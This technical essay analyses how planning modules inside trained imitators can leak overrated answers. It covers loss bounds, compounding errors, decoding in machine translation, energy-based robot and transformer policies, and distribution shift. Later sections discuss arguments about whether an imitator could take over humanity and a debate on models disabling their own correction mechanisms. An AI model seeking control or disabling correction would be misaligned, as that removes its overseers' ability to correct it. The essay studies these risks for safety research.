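A low loss limits how often overrated candidates can appear in the imitator's answers to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions, whatever the network computes internally.

### An imitator with no excess loss

With p(y | x) and q(y | x) as before for the overseer's and the imitator's probabilities, the loss on question x splits into two parts:

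−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q),

where the sums run over all answers y. The first part is the overseer's own unpredictability, which no imitator can reduce. The second is the KL divergence between the overseer's answers and the imitator's. Its average over questions is the excess imitation loss ε, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p.

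An imitator with ε = 0 therefore gives every answer exactly as often as the overseer does, on every question that could have appeared in training. The tilt L(x), which compares the average overrating in the imitator's and overseer's answers, is then zero. This holds even if the module always chooses the capture that loses the queen and the readout always replaces it with the teacher's move.

### Answers the overseer never gives

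Real imitators have some excess loss. Suppose the overseer never gives a certain kind of answer, but the imitator gives it with probability r on some question. That leaves probability 1 − r for all the answers the overseer might give. Even if the imitator divides this remainder in the right proportions, each of those answers gets 1 − r times its correct probability. This adds −log(1 − r) to the loss on that question, and any other division adds more.

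The rate r can differ between questions. Because −log(1 − r) rises faster and faster as r grows, a given average rate costs least when r is the same everywhere. The average rate is therefore at most

1 − e^(−ε),

which is about ε when ε is small. For ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.0198, or about 2 per cent of answers.

The loss depends only on the overseer's answers, so training doesn't penalize bad answers directly. Giving probability to a bad answer raises the loss only because it leaves less for the good ones.

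Shifts among answers that the overseer does give add much less to the imitator's loss. Pinsker's inequality, a general result about probability distributions, limits the average change in the probability of any kind of answer to √(ε/2). For ε = 0.02 that is 0.10, five times the limit for answers the overseer never gives. A shift this large is possible at about that loss. Suppose the chess teacher plays the rook move half the time and a pawn advance the other half, and the evaluator overrates the pawn advance. An imitator that plays the advance 60 per cent of the time has an excess loss of 0.0204 nats. A shift of one percentage point would add 0.0002 nats, whereas giving a 1 per cent probability to a move she never plays would add 0.01 nats.

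A low loss therefore allows the most leakage toward answers the overseer sometimes gives. Such leakage is usually milder, since she finds those answers acceptable at least sometimes.

### What a leak costs during training

In the running example, one candidate in 1,000 is severely overrated, and the selector picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. Suppose the overseer never gives an overrated answer, the readout copies the module's choice, and the imitator gives its other answers in the same proportions as the overseer. The imitator then avoids overrated answers with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the flaw raises its expected log loss on the overseer's answers by −n log 0.999 nats, or about a thousandth of a nat per candidate.

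| Candidates considered | Severely overrated answers | Excess loss from the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 nats |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.10 nats |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 nats |

The training gradient against the flaw is large in the last row and very small in the first. If a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of a bad answer, the gradient on that number is exactly r, which is 0.63 with 1,000 candidates and 0.01 with ten. The gradient also shrinks as the leak does, so with plain gradient descent and a fixed step size, reducing a leak from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as many steps as reducing it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

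Training can even make a leak more common. Searching 100 candidates instead of 10 adds 0.09 nats of loss through the flaw. If the wider search also helps the imitator match the overseer's ordinary answers, and this lowers the loss by more than 0.09 nats, the total loss falls. Training selects only for lower loss, so it would favour the wider search even though bad answers would rise from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

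### Rare answers in large numbers

If an imitator gives bad answers at a rate of 0.001, its imitation error rises by about 0.001 nats, which is easy to overlook, but over a million answers it gives about 1,000 bad ones. At a rate of one in a million, the error rises by a millionth of a nat, and a million answers still have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one bad one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in the discussion of Evan Hubinger's proposal, *a positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic ai*. One commenter had considered copying a trustworthy person, Bob, and having the copies do an enormous amount of work. Yudkowsky replied that the imitated Bobs would be imperfect and would become deadly at that scale. He more or less accepted another reader's interpretation that this holds even if the copying errors are random. Hubinger agreed that this was a legitimate objection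 to plain imitative amplification, but said it didn't apply to his own proposal, which calls for a model that is really trying to imitate.

The bound supports part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the number of bad answers it allows grows in proportion to the amount of work. Whether those answers are deadly depends on how much damage one of them can do, which the loss doesn't measure. Suppose the engineer with the design document never misspells "valve" and never leaves out a pump failure that would flood the plant. An imitator that misspells "valve" in one answer out of 1,000 has the same excess loss as one that leaves out the pump failure equally often.

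The same is true of the tilt. The severely overrated candidates in the running example score 15 points too high, so giving one in every 1,000 answers adds about 0.015 points to the average overrating. If they scored 15,000 points too high, the same rate would add 15 points without increasing the training penalty. Limiting the rate of bad answers therefore limits the average harm only if something else limits the harm of each one.

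### Why the training loss does not reveal ε

Suppose an imitator of the chess teacher has an average loss of 0.71 nats on new positions. If the teacher chooses evenly between two good moves in every position, her unpredictability accounts for log 2, or 0.69 nats, of that loss, leaving an excess ε of about 0.02. But if she always plays the same move in a given position, ε is the full 0.71, and the bound allows the imitator to choose moves she never plays up to 51 per cent of the time.

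Someone could separate the two parts by putting each position to her many times and measuring how much her answers vary. This doesn't work for page-long answers, because she would almost never write the same page twice. If two imitators are tested on the same questions, the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses, so the worse one's ε is at least that large. But this doesn't show how much excess loss the better one still has.

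Designers can estimate ε directly by averaging log p − log q over the overseer's answers if the overseer is a model whose probabilities they can read, as in much ordinary distillation. This doesn't work when a person writes the final answer with a model's help, as in amplification, because there are no such probabilities.

### Why some errors persist

A network with limited capacity can have a small average loss and still fail almost every time on rare questions. Suppose one free pawn in 1,000 is bait, and capturing it loses the queen. The teacher takes every safe pawn and always leaves the bait. A network too small to recognize the traps must use the same probability of capturing for all free pawns. Its loss is lowest when that probability is 99.9 per cent, which leaves an excess of 0.0079 nats. The imitator makes a losing capture in only about one of these positions in 1,000, well within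 the bound, but it loses the queen in 99.9 per cent of the traps.

A larger network could learn to recognize traps, but this would reduce its imitation loss by at most 0.0079 nats per position with a free pawn. Almost any other improvement might be a better use of the extra capacity.

Errors can also persist because many tasks share one evaluator. If the same weights score chess moves, engineering plans and summaries, a change that corrects the score for taking a pawn offered as bait may slightly alter thousands of other scores. Training favours the change only if it lowers the total loss. A mistake in a rare task can therefore remain even if a separate evaluator of the same size, trained only on that task, would have learned to avoid it.

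### Errors over many steps

Many answers consist of hundreds of words or actions, each chosen based on the earlier ones. An early mistake can put the imitator in a situation that the overseer's demonstrations never reached, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents the classical result that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the imitator errs with probability δ per step in situations that the expert reaches, it can make as many as T²δ mistakes on average over T steps, because the first mistake can happen at any step and up to T more can follow it. With δ = 0.0001 and T = 100, that is an average of up to one mistake per run, compared with 0.01 if mistakes never led to others.

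To limit how imitation errors accumulate, DAgger runs the imitator, records what the expert would do in the situations the imitator reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. Errors then grow only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided the expert could recover from the imitator's mistakes within a few steps.

For log loss, the kind used here, the outlook is better even without such help. The excess losses of the separate steps add up, so a run of T steps with an excess of ε each is like one long answer with an excess of Tε. The probability that the imitator does anything in that run that the overseer never does is therefore at most

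1 − e^(−Tε).

With ε = 0.0001, the limit on the chance of departing is 1 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 10,000. This limit applies to the imitator's own runs, even though the loss is measured only on the overseer's, because the first departure must happen in a situation the overseer could also have reached. It is also consistent with the quadratic result, because a 1 per cent chance of departing, followed by up to 100 mistakes, still allows an average of one mistake per run.

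Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used a closely related measure of difference between whole runs to show how much data an imitator needs. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall in total reward is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n,

where R is the most that a run can earn, |Π| is the number of different policies the imitator could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear. If the expert's choices vary, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

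These results assume that the imitator can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, longer runs did not hurt imitators of a simulated walker or an Atari player. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, imitators did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the expert's behaviour became more complex and needed a larger network.

Other work also suggests that limited capacity is the main difficulty. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that imitators of simulated robots fell further behind as runs got longer, and suggested that their inability to represent the expert mattered more than a shortage of data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proved that predicting one word at a time can amplify errors when the imitator can't represent the expert. Better methods exist in principle, but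 the improvement any efficient algorithm can achieve is limited.

The results for log loss don't apply to every kind of action. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), log loss doesn't work when the expert always chooses one exact value from a continuous range, such as the angle of a robot's joint. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) showed that in such tasks, an ordinary small training error can double at every step. Written answers avoid this problem because each word comes from a finite list.

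The bound assumes an overseer who never slips, so it does not cover one who slips occasionally, though copying those slips is not leakage. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies imitators that learn from a noisy expert's demonstrations but have to perform as well as the same expert without the noise. If noise affects one step in 20, only about 0.6 per cent of 100-step demonstrations are free of it. The paper proves that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Letting the imitator act and asking the noisy expert about each step avoids this growth. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the paper's version of this method did better than ordinary imitation when the expert was very noisy.

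### Would an accurate imitator do what no human does?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a highly advanced imitator is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then let everyone die, because it should imitate people well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that behaved this way would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one.

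Much of their paper responds to arguments that something inside the predictor could take over. One argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, starts from his claim that a predictor of people must choose what to think about. The part that makes these choices, which they call a subagent, has the goal of predicting accurately. Since control over humanity would help with most goals, the subagent would try to get it.

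Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent would need to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Until its prediction is finished, those choices have only changed what the computer calculates next. A model in which they affect nothing else is simpler and explains the subagent's experience equally well. The subagent may know a lot about the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but to compare possible actions it also needs a model of what would happen if it chose differently. Connecting its choices to one particular computer on Earth makes that model more complex. The subagent would therefore have no reason to look for a way out.

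They also reject the argument that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner that would act on its own plans. A planning subroutine may work out which emails someone should send to get computers built, but its output is only a set of values in memory, and computing them does not send the emails.

These replies are fairly convincing about takeover, but leakage requires much less. The chess module only has to pass an overrated move to a readout that writes it down. It doesn't need to have beliefs about the world outside the computation or carry out a plan.

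They also argue that training would gradually remove a subagent with its own goals, even if the subagent shared its parameters with the part that imitates people. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs, then gradually loses its ability with songs if training continues on pictures alone. The comparison doesn't fit an evaluator that overrates bait, because the scores that mislead the module about the trapped queen also help it find good moves in ordinary positions. Training would therefore tend to preserve them.

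The bound only partly supports the main argument. An imitator with no excess loss would never do anything that no human does, at least on questions like those in training. With a small excess loss, it could do so on rare occasions and still be a good imitation. If it gave an inhuman answer once in a million times, a judge would have to read about a million answers to find one.

Taking control of humanity would presumably require a long series of inhuman actions. If each had a probability of one in 1,000 and the errors were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but an evaluator that overrates the first step of a bad plan may well overrate the second. The bound for whole runs does not assume independence, but it makes a takeover improbable only if the total excess loss over the run is small. It gives no special protection against a single harmful answer, such as a report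 that leaves out the pump failure.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, described an imitator with stronger guarantees, designed to underestimate the probability of every action and use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help. They proved a limit on how likely this imitator is to cause any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, even though it starts out knowing nothing.

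In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) considered keeping a reward-seeking agent close to an imitator, as language model developers commonly do. They argue that staying close to a cautious imitator could prevent the agent from doing something its demonstrators never attempt. They do not extend this guarantee to ordinary imitators trained on log loss, and how to build a practical cautious imitator remains an open question.

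## When the module scores answers by how likely the overseer is to give them

Training rewards an imitator only for matching the overseer, so the most natural score for an evaluator inside it is an estimate of how likely the overseer is to give each candidate answer. In the trapped queen example, training was already turning the evaluator into a predictor of the teacher's choices. Searching for the answer with the highest such score can go badly wrong, even if every estimate is exactly right.

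### The likeliest answer is not a typical one

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and only one has 100. The tosses will give between 50 and 70 heads about 97 per cent of the time, and practically never 100.

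If the overseer answers a question by tossing a coin biased towards heads 100 times and writing down the results, an imitator that picks the likeliest sequence will write 100 heads every time. This happens because the imitator always picks the likeliest answer, whereas a faithful imitator would give each answer as often as the overseer does. Strictly, this is not leakage, because the scores contain no errors that selection could exploit.

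Long written answers have the same problem. Suppose the engineer with the design document replies "No major risks" once in 1,000 times and otherwise writes a detailed 300-word report. If each word of a report has a probability of one half given the words before it, any particular report has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. The three-word reply is by far the most likely single answer, so a maximizing imitator would always give it.

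Picking the likeliest answer also makes errors in the estimated probabilities far more harmful. Suppose the engineer always writes a detailed report, but the evaluator gives a blank page a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and each particular report an even lower one. The error adds only about 10⁻⁵⁰ nats to the excess imitation loss, and an imitator that sampled from the estimated probabilities would almost never hand in a blank page, but one that picked the likeliest answer would do so every time. The earlier bound on answers the overseer never gives applies to the probabilities with which an imitator actually answers, so it gives no protection if a selector maximizes over those probabilities.

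### Machine translation, 2017 to 2020

Machine translation is the best-studied case. A translation network learns from human translations to predict the probability of each word, given the source sentence and the preceding words. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole translation. Ordinary code outside the network then uses the network's probabilities to search for a likely translation. Because the search runs outside the network, it is not a planning module, and the training loss does not depend on what it finds.

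The usual method was beam search. With a beam size of ten, the program extends each of its ten most likely partial translations with every possible next word, keeps the ten most likely results, and repeats until the top one is complete. Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that wide beams made translations worse, even though a wider beam finds more likely ones. In an English–German test described in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a beam size of ten and then fell as the translations became too short.

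Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found where this trend ends. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation already less likely than the best complete one. This let it find the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. BLEU, the quality measure below, compares short runs of words in a translation with those in a human translation, and higher is better.

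| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the likeliest translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest next word each time | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The network's most likely translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and almost always empty for sentences longer than 40 word pieces. With a larger and better network, the empty translation was still the most likely one for 25.8 per cent of sentences. Beam search had worked well because it usually failed to find the most likely translation. Even with a beam of 100, it missed that translation 54 per cent of the time.

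Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length, a common remedy, restored normal lengths. On the part of the test set where exact search with this remedy could finish, it scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

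Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that researchers had blamed the networks for a fault of the search. They trained networks to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from the network's probabilities. These samples matched human translations reasonably well in length and choice of words, and usually better than beam search results did. On text unlike the training data, the beam search result appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the German–English sentences and at most 8.4 per cent of the Nepali and Sinhala ones, so the network usually assigned that result a low probability.

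The empty translation was rare too. On text like the training data, it appeared among the 1,000 draws for between 7 and 29 per cent of sentences, depending on the languages, and then usually only once. Human translators hardly ever leave a sentence blank, so even a probability of one in 1,000 is probably too high. But an output with that probability can be the likeliest only if the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of good translations. In some of these tests, all 1,000 draws were different for more than 80 per cent of sentences. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the likeliest translation is essentially arbitrary. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a network should be judged by its whole distribution, but also examines why the likeliest outputs are bad and whether maximizing can still be useful.

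Random draws were more faithful to the network's training data but scored worse as translations. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, single draws averaged 25.9 on familiar text, compared with 29.4 for beam search. The coin example may partly explain this. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a guess of 100 heads matches a fresh run of tosses in 60 places on average, while a second random run matches in only 52. An answer that nobody would give can therefore get a higher score when the score counts matches.

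Eikema and Aziz recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so it scores very low. With 30 draws, this method averaged 30.2 on familiar text and 28.8 on the other test text, where beam search scored 28.6. The method produces good translations but does not reproduce the network's distribution. It would favour sequences with too many heads if it were applied to the coin, with similarity measured by matching tosses.

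Current chatbots, which also translate, usually pick each word at random according to its probability and do not search for the most likely whole answer. Many first make the more likely words somewhat more likely still, which moves their answers partway from typical toward most likely.

### Robots that choose the lowest-energy action

An imitator trained by implicit behavioural cloning cannot produce any answer without searching, whereas in translation programmers could replace the search without changing the network. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained robots to imitate demonstrations. Their network takes in a situation and a possible action and gives the pair a number called an energy. Low energy means the demonstrator is likely to choose the action, so energy is a score with its sign reversed. The robot searches for the action with the lowest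 energy and carries it out.

A training step starts with one recorded situation and the demonstrator's action in it. The program adds false actions, typically 256, drawn at random from the allowed range. It computes the energy of each action and gives the action a share proportional to exp(−energy). The loss is −log of the share given to the demonstrator's action.

Suppose the demonstrator's action has an energy of 1 and three false actions have energies of 0, 3 and 3. Their shares are 25, 68, 3.4 and 3.4 per cent. Training raises the energy of each false action in proportion to its share, so the one at 0 rises 20 times as fast as either of the others. It also lowers the energy of the demonstrator's action in proportion to the false actions' combined share of 75 per cent. As in the chess example, training mainly corrects the most tempting wrong choice, but here only if the program drew it.

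Random draws often miss such actions. Suppose an action consists of 16 numbers, and a false dip in the energy spans a tenth of the range of each number. The dip then fills only 10⁻¹⁶ of the space, so 256 random draws will practically never land in it. Florence and colleagues therefore also used Langevin sampling, which starts at random points and repeatedly moves each one downhill in energy, with some added noise. The final points become the false actions. Training thus searches for the evaluator's mistakes in much the same way as the robot will later search for an action, and raises the energy where it finds them.

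To choose an action, the simpler version of the search generates 16,384 random actions. It resamples them with probabilities proportional to exp(−energy), adds noise, and repeats this with half as much noise. It then takes the action with the lowest energy. In a test where a particle had to visit two places in turn, this search failed once actions had more than five dimensions. Langevin sampling worked reliably up to 16 dimensions and occasionally at 32. It took twice as many steps when acting as in training.

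In a test where a real robot had to push a block into a slot with a tolerance of one millimetre, the method scored 83 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a similar network that output an action directly. One reason is that a network trained to minimize squared error averages over the demonstrator's choices. If she sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the average path hits the obstacle, while a search for the lowest energy finds a path on one side.

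Florence and colleagues also asked whether small errors in the energy could cause large errors in the chosen action. Let the ideal energy be twice the distance from a situation and action to the nearest correct pair, and suppose the learned energy is within ε of it everywhere. A correct action has an ideal energy of 0, so its learned energy is below ε. The chosen action has the lowest learned energy, so its learned energy is also below ε. Its ideal energy is then below 2ε, and its distance from the nearest correct pair is below ε. The chosen action is therefore always close to one that is correct in the same situation or a very similar one.

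The theorem is consistent with the optimizer's curse because it assumes an error of at most ε everywhere, which rules out the rare, deep dips that a search would exploit. It shows that such an energy function exists, but Florence and colleagues note that training may not find it. They also point out that the theorem does not guarantee that every correct action can be chosen. If two actions are equally correct, a tiny error can give one of them slightly lower energy, and the robot will then never choose the other.

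Later work found that the training loss was a poor guide to how these robots behaved. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced a competing method, showed the loss falling smoothly while the success rate went up and down, and attributed this to inaccurate sampling of false actions. As *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) explains, the exact loss requires an integral over every possible action, which implicit cloning only approximates. If no sampled false action lands in a dip in the energy, the approximate loss can be low even though the robot chooses the action at that dip. The earlier bounds on leakage require the exact loss, so they do not apply here.

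Searching harder for false actions can also lead training to penalize valid ones. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) points out that some of the low-energy actions may be valid ones that the demonstrator happened not to choose. With many demonstrations of the same situation, these penalties would balance out, because each valid action would also appear as the demonstrator's choice, but a robot rarely sees exactly the same situation twice. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) replaced the loss and trained a second model alongside the first to propose false actions. With these and other changes, energy-based policies became competitive with diffusion methods.

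### Transformers that refine a guess

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, put the search inside the training loop. Their language model reads the text so far together with a guess about the next word, and gives the pair an energy. One training step works as follows:

1. The guess starts out random.
2. The program computes which small change to the guess would lower its energy fastest, and moves the guess that way.
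3. It repeats this until it has taken two or three steps in all.
4. It compares the final guess with the real next word, using the ordinary log loss.
5. It traces the loss back through every step of the descent and adjusts the network, so that the same descent would end closer to the real word.

With two steps, this takes about 6.7 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer. Gladstone and colleagues could not keep training stable with more than three steps.

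If the descent ends in a false dip, the loss is high, and the last step reshapes the energy so that the descent goes elsewhere. The program does this without listing false answers, but it corrects only the places that the descent reaches. To reach more of them, Gladstone and colleagues added noise to the descent, resumed some old descents where they had stopped, and varied the size and number of steps. On a test of matching brackets, extra steps then reduced perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 7 per cent. Running several descents and keeping the guess with the lowest energy brought the reduction to 19 per cent. With a fixed step size, extra steps made perplexity slightly worse, and even with the choice among guesses there was almost no gain.

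*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such models can use extra computation to refine each candidate with more steps, or to produce more candidates to choose from with more restarts. Using both, Gladstone and colleagues improved performance by up to 29 per cent on text unlike the training data. An ordinary transformer cannot use more computation on a single word.

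Early in training, choosing the lowest-energy guess out of ten was sometimes worse than choosing it out of two, probably because the trained imitator's own search had found an overrated candidate, meaning a bad prediction with low energy. With more training data, ten guesses became better than two, and Gladstone and colleagues infer that such candidates will be hard to find in larger models. The evidence for this is weak, because a search over ten candidates is too small to reveal rare errors.

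These language models take the guess with the lowest energy, but they avoid the problem with the coin because each guess is a set of probabilities for every possible next word, not a single word. Log loss is lowest when those probabilities equal the overseer's, so the best guess for the coin is "60 per cent heads". The program can then toss a coin with those odds.

Images gave the opposite result. When Gladstone and colleagues trained the model to draw pictures from captions, each candidate answer was a single picture, but hundreds of different photographs could fit a caption such as "giraffe with a long neck". The model often produced a blur. They think training creates one broad region of good scores around all the valid pictures, with the best score near their average. The best-scoring picture would then be unlike any real photograph.

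Nothing in this training makes exp(−energy) the right weighting for choosing among finished guesses, so sampling that way may restore variety but in the wrong proportions. The loss depends on where each descent ends, not on how much lower one end point is than another. The steepness of the landscape also depends on the step size. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) found that small steps forced an image network to produce very steep slopes, which made training unstable, while overly large steps left the landscape too coarse.

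Results from 2026 suggest that energy functions can work well when training accounts for variety. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) uses one learned energy to refine an answer, decide when to stop and choose among candidates. The method solved 99.4 per cent of hard Sudoku puzzles with a single attempt each. A Sudoku has only one solution, so the likeliest answer and a typical answer are the same. Another puzzle, placing ten queens on a ten-by-ten board so that none attacks another, has many solutions. Training on varied paths to different solutions raised the share of distinct solutions found to 92.0 per cent, from 57.5 per cent for earlier methods. Finding every solution is still easier than matching how often an overseer would give each one.

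In robotics, *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) presents EnergyFlow, which learns an energy function by training its gradient to move random starting points to the demonstrator's actions. EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials on a standard set of tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent for Diffusion Policy and 78.8 per cent for a robot controller based on energy-based transformers.

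### Selectors that reproduce the overseer's answers

If the module's probabilities are accurate, sampling an answer from them reproduces the overseer's distribution exactly. Any rule that gives extra weight to likely answers distorts that distribution, and the distortion grows as the module searches more.

| Selector, with perfect estimates | Average number of heads in 100 |
|---|---|
| Draw one sequence according to its probability | 60 |
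| Draw one according to the square of its probability | 69 |
| Draw 100 according to their probabilities, keep the likeliest | 72 |
| Draw 1,000 according to their probabilities, keep the likeliest | 75 |
| Take the likeliest of all sequences | 100 |

The right rule also depends on the proposer. Suppose the proposer generates candidate c with probability g(c) and the overseer gives it with probability p(c). When choosing from a large set of candidates, the selector has to weight each one in proportion to p(c)/g(c). If the proposer generates every candidate equally often, the selector should weight them by p(c). If the proposer already generates answers as often as the overseer gives them, all the weights are equal and the selector should ignore the score.

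In implicit cloning, a search can match the demonstrator's distribution and then depart from it. Suppose the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left 60 per cent of the time, the energies are accurate, and the added noise is negligible. After the first resampling, about 60 per cent of the candidate actions pass on the left. The second resampling applies the same weights again and raises this to 69 per cent. The search then picks the candidate with the lowest energy, so the robot goes left every time.

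One advantage of a planning module inside an imitator over beam search is that the training loss includes the effect of its selector. If the module always chose the most likely answer and the readout copied it, the imitator would give every other answer zero probability, and its loss would be infinite the first time the overseer gave a different one. Training therefore pushes the module toward drawing answers at random, or the readout toward restoring the missing variety. It does so only on questions where the overseer's answers vary. If nearly all of the chess teacher's training positions had one clearly best move, a module that always chose the most likely move would match her almost perfectly. In a new position where she would choose among five good moves, it would play the same one every time.

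## What changes when the inputs or the search effort change after training

Imitation training corrects a planning module only on the questions in its data, and only at the search effort the network used during training. In the running example, where one candidate in 1,000 is severely overrated, a module that picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates leaks in 1 per cent of its answers. If the same module considers 1,000 candidates after training, it leaks in 63 per cent, even though its weights and the accuracy of its evaluator have not changed.

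### More candidates with the same weights

With only ten candidates, training does little to correct this flaw. Even if training makes the overrated candidates much rarer, searching more later can bring the leak back.

| Severely overrated candidates | Excess loss in training, with 10 candidates | Leakage with 10 candidates | Leakage with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 nats | 1.0% | 63% |
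| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 nats | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 nats | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To keep the leak to 1 per cent with 1,000 candidates, training with ten candidates would have to reduce the loss caused by the flaw to 0.0001 nats. Almost any other improvement would lower the loss by more.

Search effort can increase after training without any change to the weights. Designers can give a Sokoban network idle steps before its first move, or let an energy-based model refine its guess for longer. They can also run a looped network, which passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly, for more passes than it had in training. A network may also use more computation on a hard problem without designers arranging it, as the Sokoban network did when it walked in circles.

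The damage depends on which part of the network was corrected during training. Suppose that in the trapped queen position, training left the capture's score at 0.80 but taught the proposer to generate it only once in about 2,000 draws. A selector that takes the highest-scoring move then chooses the capture 0.5 per cent of the time with ten draws and 39 per cent with 1,000. If training had instead lowered the capture's score below the rook move's, extra draws would do no harm. A readout that had learned to replace the capture would also keep doing so, but a wider search may pass it other bad moves that it never received in training.

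### Questions the evaluator never learned from

New questions can cause the same failure even without extra search. Training corrects a candidate's score only if the selector favours that candidate on some training question, so the evaluator's errors may all remain on an unfamiliar question. If the evaluator severely overrates one candidate in ten on such questions, instead of one in 1,000, a module with ten candidates leaks in 65 per cent of its answers.

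The limit that a low loss places on bad answers also weakens. If each kind of question comes up at most w times as often in use as in training, bad answers come up at most w times as often, so the limit becomes

w (1 − e^(−ε)).

In the earlier example of a network too small to recognize traps, one free pawn in 1,000 was bait and the excess loss ε was 0.0079 nats. If an opponent discovers the weakness and makes half of all free pawns bait, bait becomes 500 times as common as in training, so w is 500. The limit is then 3.9, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1. The imitator now loses its queen in about half of these positions. For a kind of question that never appeared in training, w is undefined.

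### Yudkowsky and Christiano on "weird squiggles"

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether training can remove such errors, in the comments on an FAQ about Christiano's research agenda, iterated amplification.

Yudkowsky expected a trained function to match its target on most inputs but go wrong on some that look typical, like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. He called these "weird squiggles" and thought that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. A powerful system would then run into its own squiggles, because it optimizes its outputs, and any output that achieves a hard goal is unusual compared with a random one. A squiggle might be as large as a hidden optimizer with its own goals, or just a flaw, such as an evaluator's error, that breaks the system when it searches hard.

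He pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. He argued that if faithful copying were as easy as Christiano seemed to assume, these networks would have worked almost the first time anyone tried them.

Christiano answered that he didn't know what "squiggles" meant beyond the ordinary fact that models can do badly on unfamiliar data. He entirely agreed that a model trained on normal inputs might fail on the strange ones that powerful optimization produces. "But in fact you train the model on precisely the weird inputs" that the system generates, he wrote, and you retrain each time those inputs change. He thought the evidence was consistent with neural networks achieving a regret bound in practice. Such a bound limits how much worse a learner does, over a long sequence of questions with feedback, than the best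 model it could have learned. He guessed that classifying every adversarially altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data, and that with enough of both, training on altered images would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano considered rare, irreversible failures the hard case. A model might fail in a new situation by disabling the mechanism meant to correct it, and retraining would then be no help, even if the failure happened in a laboratory. He hoped to train models that never fail in this way on any input. He thought this might be easier than training them to match the overseer exactly, because a model can stay well away from anything irreversible.

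To find such failures in advance, he wanted the amplified overseer to search repeatedly for inputs on which the new model would behave badly. If the overseer did this badly 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the tests would fail, but that would not mean the model caused a disaster 10 per cent of the time. The overseer would need some way to expose failures more readily than the situations the model meets in use, such as the ability to look inside the model or set its internal activity directly.

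Other participants challenged both parts of Christiano's argument. One objected that avoiding catastrophe is not a separate, bounded part of a large task such as preventing nuclear war. Splitting the task into small decisions helps if their errors are independent, but a bad model would probably get many of them wrong in the same way. Another participant pointed out that a regret bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they occur. If the bound still allowed 1,000 mistakes when training ended, the learner could get the next 1,000 questions wrong. Christiano agreed, and also agreed that a deployed model could do arbitrarily badly until it learned from corrective data.

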